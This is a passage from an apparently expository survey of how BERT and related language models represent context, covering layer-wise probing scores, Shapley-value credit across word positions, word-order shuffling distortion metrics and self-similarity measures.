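For these reasons the baselines matter more than the raw score. The most useful baseline, P-BERT, replaces the word's vector with the average of the context-free piece vectors in its sentence. This average includes the same context words as BERT's input but uses no word order or attention. P-BERT scores 67.0 out of 100 on the test set, and the same method with fastText vectors scores 70.7. Even random vectors score 63.0, presumably because a probe can still partly recognise which words were averaged.

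The appendix to *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations* gives the test score for every layer. Zhao and colleagues number the blocks from 0 to 11, which the table lists as layers 1 to 12. The last two columns are derived from their scores.

| Layer | F1 (out of 100) | Gain over previous layer | Lead over P-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | – | −2.5 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
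| 3 | 70.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 73.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 76.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 77.7 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 79.0 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 81.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 82.4 | 1.4 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 82.8 | 0.4 | 15.8 |
| 11 | 83.0 | 0.2 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 83.1 | 0.1 | 16.1 |

Layer 1 scores lower than P-BERT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the attention in the bottom layers spreads broadly over the sentence, which would produce something close to an average. Layer 2 overtakes P-BERT, and layer 3 overtakes the fastText average by a tenth of a point. The lead over P-BERT is largest at layer 12, at 0.16 on the F1 scale from 0 to 1. The top layers are too close to rank, with layer 11 scoring 83.6 and layer 12 scoring 83.5 on the development set.

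### Level and increment

Zhao and colleagues draw two conclusions from these scores that seem to conflict: BERT solves semantic tasks mainly in its higher layers, and the strongest contextualization happens in the lower ones. The first is about a layer's level, meaning the score $s_\ell$ that a probe reaches there. The second is about its increment, $\Delta_\ell = s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}$, meaning how much that score exceeds the score one layer below. The two are related by

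$$s_\ell = s_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{\ell} \Delta_k$$

The level is a running total, so it is highest at the top layer whenever every layer adds something, however little. It is useful for choosing vectors for a practical task. The increment is a better guide to where the model computes the word's contextual meaning, because a high level at layer 12 may consist almost entirely of information that was already in layer 9.

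The score rises by 18.6 points between layers 1 and 12. Layers 2–4 add 9.2 of these points, layers 5–8 add 7.3 and layers 9–12 add 2.1. A point may be harder to gain when the score is already high, so each layer's gain can instead be divided by the points still needed for a perfect score. The result is 12% for layer 2, 11% for layer 5, about 10% for layers 4 and 8, and about 2% or less for layers 10–12. On this scale, interpretation continues at a fairly even pace until layer 9 and then almost stops.

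The table also lacks an increment for layer 1, the first layer at which context can have an effect, because Zhao and colleagues did not run this test on the input embeddings. A related experiment gives a hint of how much layer 1 adds. They averaged each word's vectors over all its labelled occurrences and trained probes to predict every class the word can have. The probes scored 65.2 on the input embeddings and 74.4 on the layer-1 averages, and no later layer added more than 1.2 points. However, context may not be the only cause of the jump at layer 1, because the first block also lets the pieces of a split word combine, and the average pools information from many sentences.

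These averaged vectors scored best at layer 10, with 80.9, not far below the 83.1 for words in single contexts. Zhao and colleagues infer that BERT's success may be due more to its powerful learning architecture than to contextualization itself. The comparison supports this only weakly, because each average is built from contextualized vectors and so still contains plenty of context, though not from one particular sentence. Listing all the classes of a word is also a different task from choosing the right one.

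Kunz and Kuhlmann also found the highest accuracy and the largest increment at different layers in their experiments on syntax. In English BERT, accuracy at predicting the position of a word's parent in the dependency tree is highest at layer 5, but the largest increment comes at layer 1. They also computed the increments by plain subtraction, as in the table above, instead of joining the two layers first. The layer with the largest increment moved by only 0.2 layers on average for words with their usual part of speech, and not at all for words with an unusual one. Plain subtraction therefore seems safe, although they tested it only on syntactic tasks.

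The choice of baseline matters far more. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each layer to layer 0 instead of the layer before, the gain for usual tags peaked at layer 7.3 on average. This comparison excludes what the word alone provides, but it still measures the total added up to each layer.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the tiny increments at layers 11 and 12 to those layers being specialised for predicting masked words. They also fine-tuned BERT, training all its weights further on a new task, and then tested the semantic classes again. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the original probe's score at layer 12 fell from 83.5 to 7.2 on the development set, but a newly trained probe still scored 73.5. Most of the information was still present in a form that the original probe could not detect, so a large drop in a fixed probe's score is poor evidence that a layer no longer encodes a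 property. The lower layers changed little under any of the four fine-tuning tasks.

### How many neighbouring words the semantic probe needs

To find out how much context the semantic classes require, Zhao and colleagues gave BERT only the target word and a window of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 words on each side. Scores rose with window size at every layer. The improvement was greatest for the windows of 2 and 4 words, and further words helped only marginally. In their summary, they put the useful range at about five words on each side.

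In the sentence "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande", the word "Zande" names a language, but elsewhere it can refer to a people. The word just before it, "speak", is enough to show that the language is meant, and a window of two words already includes it.

Other sentences lack such clues at any distance. "Chase also said he wanted Imperioli because he had been in Goodfellas" contains little to mark "Goodfellas" as a film, and the upper-layer probes misclassified it. Splitting words into pieces can also hide the evidence. In a sentence about brain development, the tokenizer splits "glutamate" into four pieces and "neurotransmitters" into six. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the noise from the many short pieces obscures the signal that the topic is biology.

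The differences between layers also depended on window size. With 8 or more words on each side, the upper layers clearly outperformed the lower ones, but with no context, all layers performed about equally badly. This indicates that the rise in the table comes from context. If the upper layers only processed the word itself more thoroughly, they should have outperformed the lower layers without any neighbours too. However, BERT was trained on long passages, so the scores may also be lower because a single word is an unusual input.

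It is still unclear whether the class is inferred from context by BERT or by the probe. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) suggest that a probe may succeed by detecting the identities of neighbouring words. If the vector for "Zande" contains a trace of "speak", a probe with 1,024 hidden units could learn that the word after "speak" tends to be a language. The window results fit both explanations equally well. P-BERT provides some evidence against the probe explanation, because it also contains the neighbours' identities, yet at most window sizes it beat only layer 1. But P-BERT loses word order, which a BERT vector may keep. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that stronger baselines and simpler probes help to estimate how hard a task is to learn, but cannot support speculation about what structure the representations encode.

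Zhao and colleagues also limited the context in part-of-speech tagging. They fine-tuned BERT on whole sentences but let each word attend only to its nearest $k$ neighbours on each side. Accuracy was 88.6% for $k=0$, 97.3% for $k=2$ and 97.7% with unlimited attention. They take this as confirmation that small windows are enough. But if the restriction applies at every layer, as their description suggests, information can travel $k$ words per layer, so with $k=2$ a word can indirectly draw on 24 words in each direction by layer 12. The median sentence in that dataset has 25 words. The only clear result is that accuracy is higher with some context than with none. The score without context is close to the 89% that Tenney and colleagues' probe reached on the input embeddings.

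### Grammatical features in 42 languages

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) examines where in a sentence the information about a word's grammatical form comes from. Its 247 tasks, built from annotated text in 42 languages, each combine a language, a part of speech and one feature (case, gender, number or tense). In the English verb-tense task, for example, the probe must label "read" in "I read your letter yesterday" as past. Every task has 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, and no target word appears in both sets.

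They tested multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model with a larger vocabulary and more training text. The probe has one hidden layer of 50 units and reads a learned weighted sum of all 12 layers and the input embeddings, so its scores under perturbation cannot be assigned to a single layer. As a baseline, they trained a small recurrent network that reads the sentence character by character and learns only from the 2,000 training sentences.

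Acs and colleagues perturbed sentences in five ways. Four of these masked words. For example, in "Then he ripped open Hermione's letter and read it out loud", they masked the target "read", the two words before it, the two words after it, or two words on each side. For the fifth, they shuffled all the words except the target. They perturbed the training sentences as well as the test sentences, so each probe could learn to use the information that was left. The scores therefore indicate how much usable information remains in the sentence, without the extra errors a probe would make on unfamiliar input.

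| Perturbation | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| Mask two words before | 88.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Mask two words after | 89.1 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Mask two words on each side | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Shuffle the context | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| Mask the target | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 |

The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over all 247 tasks. Hiding the target word lowers accuracy by far the most, since many languages mark grammar in the form of the word. Even then, mBERT reaches 75.8% from context alone, compared with 41.0% for always choosing the most common label. Masking both sides of the context lowers mBERT's accuracy by 4.4 points, while the drops from masking each side separately add up to only 3.3, so the words before and after the target carry some of the same information. Shuffling the words lowers accuracy more than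 masking the four nearest words, even though shuffling keeps every word.

These averages hide large differences between languages. Masking neighbouring words hardly affects accuracy on case in the Uralic languages, such as Finnish and Hungarian, which mark case with suffixes on the word. In Hindi and Urdu, masking the two following words lowers accuracy on case by more than 20% of its original value, while masking the two preceding words has almost no effect.

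### Dividing the credit among positions

Masking one position at a time understates its importance when another position carries the same information. Acs and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players. The players are nine positions: the target, the three nearest positions on each side, and one group each for everything further to the left and right. The experimenters mask every possible combination of positions and measure the probe's accuracy each time. The value $v(S)$ of a set $S$ of visible positions is its accuracy rescaled so that a fully masked sentence scores 0 and an intact one 1. The credit for position $i$ is then

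$$\varphi(i) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all positions and $n=9$. In words, it is the average improvement from revealing position $i$, taken over all the orders in which one could reveal the positions.

Suppose there were only two positions, the target and the word before it, and accuracy was 40% with both masked, 80% with only the target visible, 60% with only the preceding word visible, and 90% with both visible. Revealing the target adds 40 points if it is revealed first and 30 if it is revealed second, so its credit is the average, 35. The preceding word adds 20 or 10, so its credit is 15. The target therefore gets 70% of the total gain of 50 points. With nine positions, the same calculation requires $2^9 = 512$ experiments for each task.

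In XLM-RoBERTa the target received 54% of the credit on average, the words before it 27% and the words after it 19%. The figures for mBERT were 59%, 24% and 17%. The target was the most informative position in 219 of the 247 tasks. Credit fell quickly with distance, and everything beyond the third word on either side received 11% in total.

In both models, preceding words received about 45% more credit than following ones, and they had the advantage in 172 tasks. Acs and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to language, because nothing in the models' architecture favours one direction. They argue that grammatical features more often spread from a word to the words after it. A German article, for instance, often shows the case of the following noun more clearly than the noun itself does. The exceptions also have grammatical explanations. Hindi and Urdu put the markers that determine a noun's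 case after the noun, so the following word receives most of the credit for case.

The character network supports this reading, since it has a different design and no pre-training but favours the preceding words even more strongly. However, the sample is a reason for caution because it consists mostly of European languages, with Slavic languages alone supplying almost a third of the tasks. A year later, one of the paper's co-authors still listed the cause of the asymmetry as an open question in the slides for a follow-up project (Hamerlik (2024), in *Indirect Probing Experiments*).

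### What randomly initialized models showed

Acs and colleagues repeated the tests on models with random weights. When they kept the trained input embeddings but randomized the layers above, accuracy was 73.5% for mBERT and 74.7% for XLM-RoBERTa. When they also randomized the embeddings, it fell to 67.0% and 70.1%. All four scores are far above the 41.0% from always guessing the most common label, although these networks have learned nothing about how words combine. Masking the neighbouring words or shuffling the sentence changed the random models' scores by less than one point, so their probes relied on the identity of the word and its pieces.

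The surrounding words contributed to the probes' accuracy only in the trained models. Yet Alleman and colleagues found that changing the word order moved the vectors at every layer of their untrained networks. A vector can therefore be sensitive to context without containing anything about the context that helps a probe with grammar.

Classifiers sometimes score nearly as well with a random encoder as with a trained one, which critics have taken as a sign that the classifiers learn the task themselves. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) traces much of this to biased test sets for edge probing, the method Tenney and colleagues used. After the biased examples were removed, even simple classifiers did significantly better with a trained encoder than with a random one.

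Acs and colleagues report layer-by-layer results only for intact sentences. Probes on the input embeddings and the lower layers were about 10 points less accurate than probes on the weighted sum of layers, and the gap closed gradually towards the top. The first block raised mBERT's accuracy from 80% to 81.9% and left XLM-RoBERTa's at 82.2%. Probes for grammatical information in these models are therefore highly accurate only in the upper layers, and the first block adds little. In contrast, Kunz and Kuhlmann found early gains in monolingual models, and Li and Subramani found high inflection scores at every depth in English BERT. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, since only 2 of the 247 tasks are in English and many of the others concern case and gender, which often depend on other words.

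### Comparing the context that meaning and grammar need

Both semantic classes and grammatical features depend mostly on nearby words, but the two studies tested this differently. Zhao and colleagues removed all of the context except the nearest words to test whether those were sufficient, and for semantic classes they largely were. Acs and colleagues masked the nearest words to test whether they were necessary. For grammatical features they seldom were, because the word's own form and the more distant words made up for most of the loss. The Shapley values are the closest match to the window experiment, and in them about three quarters of the context's credit goes to the three nearest words on each side.

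These studies do not establish whether meaning needs more context than grammar. Semantic probes did badly without neighbours, while grammatical probes got most of their information from the target, but the studies used different models, languages and scoring rules. The amount of context needed also varies more within grammar than these averages suggest. For example, a Finnish case ending needs almost no context, while a Hindi noun's case depends on the next word.

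Distance from the target is also only a rough measure of a word's relevance. In his follow-up, Hamerlik masked the words that a parse tree links to the target instead of its immediate neighbours. On average, this reduced accuracy less than masking two words before or after the target, but more than masking random words. The linked words mattered more when the target was masked too. Masking an adjective along with the target it modifies lowered accuracy by about 6% compared with masking the target alone. Masking the subject along with the target lowered it by 10.46%, and by 15% when the target was a verb. Subjects and verbs agree in number and person, so the subject can reveal these features when the verb is masked.

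A model may not need the context to classify a word, even when it has the full sentence. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained a probe on each layer of BERT-base to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind. They divided the test nouns by whether a probe on the context-free word embedding already favoured the correct role. For example, "chef" is a likely subject of "chopped" and "onion" a likely object, whatever the word order. Accuracy was high from layer 0 upwards for such predictable nouns, but for nouns in unexpected roles, such as inanimate subjects, it rose gradually through the first half of the network and was high only after the middle layers. Predictable nouns are much more common, so the average over all nouns is high at every layer and does not show this rise.

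## Shuffling and swapping words in the sentence

Alleman and colleagues measured the effect of context directly on the vectors, whereas probes measure it through a label, such as a semantic class or a case. They rearranged the words of a sentence, ran BERT on both versions and calculated how far the vectors had moved at each layer. Both versions contain the same words, so only their order can cause a difference. The sentences come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-checked parse trees, and most of the results are for the cased version of BERT-base.

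### Three ways to rearrange a sentence

The simplest rearrangement is to cut a sentence from left to right into blocks of $n$ words and shuffle the blocks. Alleman and colleagues tried every block size from 1 to 7 on sentences of at least ten words. One of their examples is "The market 's pessimism reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit".

| Block size | Shuffled sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 | market pessimism the 's Detroit in The gloomy reflects outlook |
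| 3 | The market 's gloomy outlook in pessimism reflects the Detroit |
| 5 | the gloomy outlook in Detroit The market 's pessimism reflects |

About the same number of words change position whatever the block size, but more words keep their neighbours when the blocks are larger. Of the nine pairs of adjacent words in the original sentence, shuffling single words preserves none in these examples, shuffling blocks of three preserves six, and shuffling blocks of five preserves eight. If a layer's vectors depend only on near neighbours, they should change a lot with small blocks and hardly at all with large blocks.

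Block shuffling ignores grammar, so Alleman and colleagues also swapped pairs of phrases. A phrase here is a unit of the parse tree that contains no smaller unit. In "the old dog chased a cat across the yard", swapping "the old dog" with "a cat" gives "a cat chased the old dog across the yard". The control swaps two strings that have the same lengths as the phrases but cross phrase boundaries. Swapping "old dog chased" with "cat across" gives "the cat across a old dog chased the yard". If BERT's vectors reflect phrases, the control should change the vectors more than the phrase swap does.

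The smallest change is to swap one pair of adjacent words in each sentence. Adjacent words can be different distances apart in the parse tree, where distance is the number of branches on the path between them. "Old" and "dog" belong to the same noun phrase, so their distance is two and swapping them breaks no phrase. "Chased" and "a" are three branches apart, and "dog" and "chased" are four. The number of phrase boundaries that a swap breaks is the distance minus two.

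### The distortion metric

Let $Z_l$ be a matrix with one row for each of the $T$ words in the sentence and one column for each of the $d$ dimensions of the vectors at layer $l$. Let $\tilde Z_l$ be the matrix for the rearranged sentence. The distortion at layer $l$ is

$$D_l = \frac{\lVert Z_l - P^{-1}\tilde Z_l \rVert_F}{\sqrt{Td}}$$

Alleman and colleagues standardize the values in both matrices by subtracting each dimension's mean over the whole treebank and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a few dimensions with large values could determine the result. $P$ is the permutation that rearranged the words, and $P^{-1}$ puts the rows back in the original order. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by $\sqrt{Td}$ makes the result comparable across sentences of different lengths and models with different vector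 sizes.

In an invented example, a model has two-dimensional vectors, and the sentence "dogs chase cats" is rearranged as "cats chase dogs". The first dimension has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Standardizing turns a raw vector of (15, 0.1) for "dogs" into (1, 1). The table gives the standardized vectors for all three words.

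| Word | In "dogs chase cats" | In "cats chase dogs" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| chase | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| cats | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The squared differences add up to 3, so the distortion is $\sqrt{3}/\sqrt{3 \cdot 2} \approx 0.71$. If the words stayed in their new order, the calculation would compare "dogs" with "cats" and give 1.08. Without standardization, the first dimension would contribute 25 to the sum of squares and the second only 0.02.

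To interpret such values, let $z$ be one entry of the original matrix and $\tilde z$ the matching entry after the rearrangement. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\tilde z)^2\right] = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1-\rho)$$

The squared Frobenius norm adds up $Td$ such terms, so it is about $2Td(1-\rho)$, and

$$D_l \approx \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Identical vectors have a distortion of 0. When the correlation $\rho$ is 0, the distortion is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, the value expected if the vectors were redrawn at random. A distortion of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and the distortion of 0.71 in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.75.

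Negatively correlated vectors would give a value above 1.41. But a rearranged sentence is unlikely to reach even 1.41, because it has the same words as the original and residual connections can carry much of their identity up to the top layer.

### How far context reaches at each layer

Shuffling single words or small blocks distorts BERT's vectors from the early layers on. Shuffling large blocks leaves the vectors in the lower layers almost unchanged and substantially distorts only those in deeper layers. The vectors in the lower layers therefore depend mostly on nearby words, while those in the upper layers also depend on more distant ones.

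The block-shuffling results do not show that the upper layers attend to more distant words. If every layer drew only on the words immediately to the left and right, shuffling large blocks would first affect the words at the edges of each block, and the disturbance would then spread inwards by one word per layer. Words in the middle of a block would therefore change only in higher layers, even though every layer had the same range.

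Either way, the pattern comes from training, since Alleman and colleagues found only flat curves in models with random weights, whatever the perturbation. *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows* (Skrill and Norman-Haignere, 2023) reports a compatible result from replacing single words. Replacements had effects over longer distances in deeper layers of RoBERTa and two left-to-right models, while in an untrained GPT-2 the effect was about the same at all distances.

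### Sensitivity to phrase boundaries

Swapping two phrases distorts BERT's vectors less than swapping two non-phrases of the same lengths. The difference also appears in the vectors of words that stay in place, so breaking up a phrase affects how BERT represents the rest of the sentence. Swapping verb phrases causes more distortion than swapping noun phrases. Verb phrases are usually longer, but Alleman and colleagues still found a strong difference in the intermediate layers after adjusting for the number of words swapped.

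The paper gives figures for swaps of adjacent words at every layer. The middle column of the table shows, in hundredths of a unit, how much more distortion a swap causes when it crosses a phrase boundary than when it stays within a phrase.

| Layer | Extra distortion across a boundary | After controlling for co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
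| 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The last column addresses a possible confound. Words in the same phrase often occur together in other texts too, so BERT might respond to familiar word pairs and not to phrases. Alleman and colleagues estimated how strongly each pair is associated with pointwise mutual information,

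$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,v) = \log \frac{p(w,v)}{p(w)\,p(v)}$$

which is 0 if the words $w$ and $v$ occur together as often as chance predicts, and higher if they occur together more often. Their regression allows distortion to depend on PMI through any smooth curve and estimates the effect of the phrase boundary that remains. From layer 2 upwards, the control removes between 19% and 35% of the difference. The rest is highly significant at each of these layers. PMI covers only pairs of words, however, so BERT could still be responding to familiar sequences of three or more.

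The small difference at layer 0 cannot come from context. It probably reflects which words happen to be in the two groups, and it is no longer significant after the control. The difference at layer 1 is no larger, so sensitivity to phrase boundaries begins at layer 2. This sensitivity reaches almost half its final size by layer 4, rises slowly through layers 5–7, jumps at layer 8 and changes little after layer 10.

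Sensitivity to phrase boundaries is highest at layer 12, which appears to conflict with the view that the middle layers encode syntax. Jawahar and colleagues' probes for tree depth and top constituents were most accurate at layers 6 and 7. The two results are compatible because distortion measures every change in a vector, whatever the changed numbers represent. Breaking a phrase may alter the upper layers' information about meaning, or about the word to predict, even if the phrase is harder to recover there with a syntactic probe.

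All of these differences are small, partly because the metric averages over the whole sentence although only two words swap places. At layer 12, the extra distortion is 0.042, about 3% of the 1.41 expected for unrelated vectors.

Distortion also increases with the tree distance between the swapped words. A swap that breaks several phrase boundaries causes more distortion than one that breaks a single boundary, and the gap widens in BERT's upper layers. The rank correlation between distortion and tree distance also increases across the layers. Because this correlation does not depend on the overall size of the distortions, its increase cannot be explained simply by every swap causing more distortion in the upper layers. BERT's upper layers therefore follow the parse tree more closely than its lower layers do.

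### The role of attention

Alleman and colleagues then tested whether changes in attention could explain this pattern. If $a^i_j$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ in the original sentence and $\tilde a^i_j$ the weight after the swap, the average change is

$$\Delta a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a^i_j \log\frac{a^i_j}{\tilde a^i_j}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a word's old and new attention weights. If its weights on two words change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$.

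Swaps that crossed a phrase boundary changed attention little or not at all in the early layers and progressively more towards the top. In most cases, attention also changed more for swaps at greater tree distances. Controlling for the change in attention substantially weakened the correlation between distortion and tree distance but did not remove it. Alleman and colleagues conclude that both attention and distortions passed up from the layer below contribute to the effect.

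The control does not show that attention is the original cause. A layer calculates its attention weights from the vectors it receives, so a change in attention at layer 9 may result from distortion at layer 8. To separate the effect of attention from that of earlier distortion, an experimenter could feed the model the swapped sentence while holding the attention weights at their values from the original sentence.

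### Other models and other metrics

Alleman and colleagues repeated the adjacent-word swaps with RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and XLNet, and found largely similar trends. DistilBERT is a smaller, six-layer model trained to imitate BERT. XLNet learns to predict words in varying orders instead of predicting masked words, so it is not strictly a masked language model.

The ALBERT result may be the most informative, because ALBERT applies a single block twelve times. If its sensitivity to phrases grows with depth as BERT's does, repeating the same block must be enough to produce that growth, without different layers learning different functions.

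They also repeated the block shuffles and phrase swaps on BERT with other measures of change, including a cosine-type correlation over all the vectors in a sentence and a more demanding check, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted sums of the original dimensions that correlate best with weighted sums of the new ones, so it detects no change if a shuffle only rotates or stretches all the vectors in the same way. CCA needs a lot of data, so they pooled the word vectors from 400 sentences and reduced them to 400 components, which kept about 90% of the variance. The results were qualitatively similar, so the distortion is more than a uniform rotation or stretching of the whole space.

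### What kind of information a swap disturbs

Distortion has no units of grammar or meaning. To find out what it affects, Alleman and colleagues trained linear probes on normal sentences and applied them to sentences with two adjacent words swapped. For a vector $x$ with the correct label $y$, and the vector $\tilde x$ after the swap, they define the impairment as the average of

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

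If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 before the swap and 0.4 after it, the impairment is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The relationship between distortion and impairment differed across three tasks. In predicting a word's part of speech, impairment was only weakly related to distortion. In predicting the grammatical category of a word's grandparent in the parse tree, impairment rose with distortion only when the swap crossed a phrase boundary. In predicting the distances between all pairs of words in the tree, impairment rose with distortion for every kind of swap, and more steeply when the swapped words were further apart in the tree. The distortion from these swaps is therefore associated with damage to BERT's representation of the sentence's overall structure.

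The test has two limits. A probe trained on normal sentences may fail on a swapped one because the vectors differ from those it was trained on, even if the information is still there. Zhao and colleagues' fixed probe failed this way after fine-tuning. All three tasks are also syntactic, so the test doesn't show how much information about meaning a swap destroys.

### Shuffling compared with typos and substitutions

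Shuffling is a fairly mild disturbance by some measures. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared six ways of damaging Wikipedia text. The table gives their results for GPT-2, a left-to-right model, at a damage rate of 30%. The middle column is the edit distance between the texts that GPT-2 generates from the clean and damaged inputs, where 0 means identical. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well and is 3.92 for clean text.

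| Damage | Change in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling tokens in one stretch | 0.39 | 6.02 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |

Shuffling changed the generated text least, and only synonym replacement raised the negative log-likelihood less. The vectors for shuffled text also stayed comparatively similar to the clean vectors at each layer. Similarity was lowest for typos and random characters.

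However, the rates are not equivalent. Replacing 30% of characters at random changes at least one letter in about 83% of five-letter words, and also changes how the model splits them into tokens. Shuffling is confined to one stretch of text, and in a left-to-right model it cannot affect the words before it. Chan and colleagues' ranking is therefore a rough guide to the severity of shuffling, and the ranking may differ for BERT.

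Even when shuffling changes the vectors greatly, a model's final answer can stay the same, at least when the words themselves give enough of a clue. *Out of Order* (2020) tested BERT-based models on examples that they had classified correctly before shuffling. Shuffling single words lowered accuracy on judging whether a sentence is grammatical to 50.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But accuracy on deciding whether one text follows logically from another was still 75.7%. When blocks of three words were shuffled instead, accuracy on this second task was 85.2%.

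### Separating syntax from sense

Alleman and colleagues' experiments show that deeper layers of BERT depend on a wider context and on phrase structure, but not that those layers encode contextual meaning. Shuffling words damages both grammar and meaning. Matched controls don't separate the two, because phrases are units of meaning as well as of grammar, and a swap that breaks up "gloomy outlook" damages both.

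To isolate sense, a perturbation has to keep the parse tree, the length of the sentence and the position of the target word, and change only what the target means. For example, "the swimmer reached the bank" and "the cashier reached the bank" have the same structure but suggest different kinds of bank. Their vectors for "bank" would differ anyway, because the subjects differ. The experiment therefore also needs a change of subject that keeps the sense, such as "the rower reached the bank". The quantity of interest at layer $l$ is

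$$d(h_l^{\text{swimmer}}, h_l^{\text{cashier}}) - d(h_l^{\text{swimmer}}, h_l^{\text{rower}})$$

where each $h_l$ is the vector for "bank" in the sentence with that subject. A positive average over many such sets would be evidence of sensitivity to sense, provided that the new subjects were equally unlike the old one in other respects. They would also have to split into the same number of word pieces, or "bank" would move.

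Another way to keep the syntax and change the meaning is to reverse who does what to whom. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, wrote 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". They compared each with its reversal, "the author saved the lawyer", and with its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the meaning but changes the syntax. In BERT's last layer, the original was closer to the reversal than to the passive for an estimated 95% or more of such sets. The same order held across layers and in three left-to-right models. People, however, rated the original as more similar to the passive.

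Part of this result may come from the words rather than the syntax, because the reversal contains exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". Denning and colleagues' second experiment used a wider range of structures, such as "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Sentence pairs with the same roles were more similar than pairs with opposite roles in only a minority of cases, and classifiers gave little evidence that the models' hidden units encoded the roles. However, some of BERT's attention heads distinguished the roles reliably. BERT therefore computes something about who did what to whom, but this has little effect on the distance between sentence vectors. A large distortion in a shuffling experiment is thus weak evidence that a layer encodes this kind of meaning.

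Other kinds of meaning may have more influence than event roles. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested how well 16 models agree on which sentences are similar, mostly using the second-to-last layer. They then altered the sentences given to one model in each pair. Changes in logical scope (what a word such as "not" applies to) reduced agreement substantially more than changes in event roles or syntactic structure. Agreement was also lower for word lists and for sentences made of nonsense words. The study measured agreement between models, not distortion within one, but its results suggest that role reversal is an unusually weak test of sensitivity to meaning.

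Vectors for single words also contain more information about roles than vectors for whole sentences. Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped subjects and objects to create sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef". In BERT's higher layers, their probes accurately identified the subject and object in both the original and the swapped sentences, even though the words were the same. To test whether the probes relied only on which noun came first, they also trained and tested probes on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Accuracy for nouns in unexpected roles fell close to chance. The higher layers thus combine word order with the rest of the sentence to represent a noun's role, even when the words alone suggest the wrong role.

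## The same word in two different sentences

This test keeps one word and replaces everything around it, whereas shuffling changes only the order of the words. If a layer's vectors for "bank" hardly differ between two unrelated sentences, they encode little context. If they differ a lot, they encode more, but the difference may have nothing to do with what "bank" means.

### Self-similarity and the random-pair baseline

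Ethayarajh ran this comparison on BERT-base, using sentence collections in which the same words recur in different contexts. For example, "dog" appears in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back". Each word needed at least five contexts. If a word $w$ occurs in $n$ sentences and has the vector $h_l^{(j)}$ at layer $l$ in sentence $j$, its self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of sentences:

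$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_l(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos\left(h_l^{(j)}, h_l^{(k)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the word's vectors point the same way in every sentence. Lower values suggest more contextualization, but anisotropy makes the raw values hard to compare across layers. Ethayarajh therefore also averages the cosines between randomly chosen words from different contexts, and subtracts this baseline:

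$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*_l(w) = \mathrm{SelfSim}_l(w) - \mathrm{Baseline}_l$$

Suppose a word's self-similarity is 0.95 at a lower layer and 0.85 at an upper one, and random pairs of words average 0.20 and 0.60 at those layers. Subtracting the averages gives adjusted values of 0.75 and 0.25. At the upper layer, two occurrences of the word are not much more alike than two unrelated words, so the unadjusted 0.85 understates how much context matters there.

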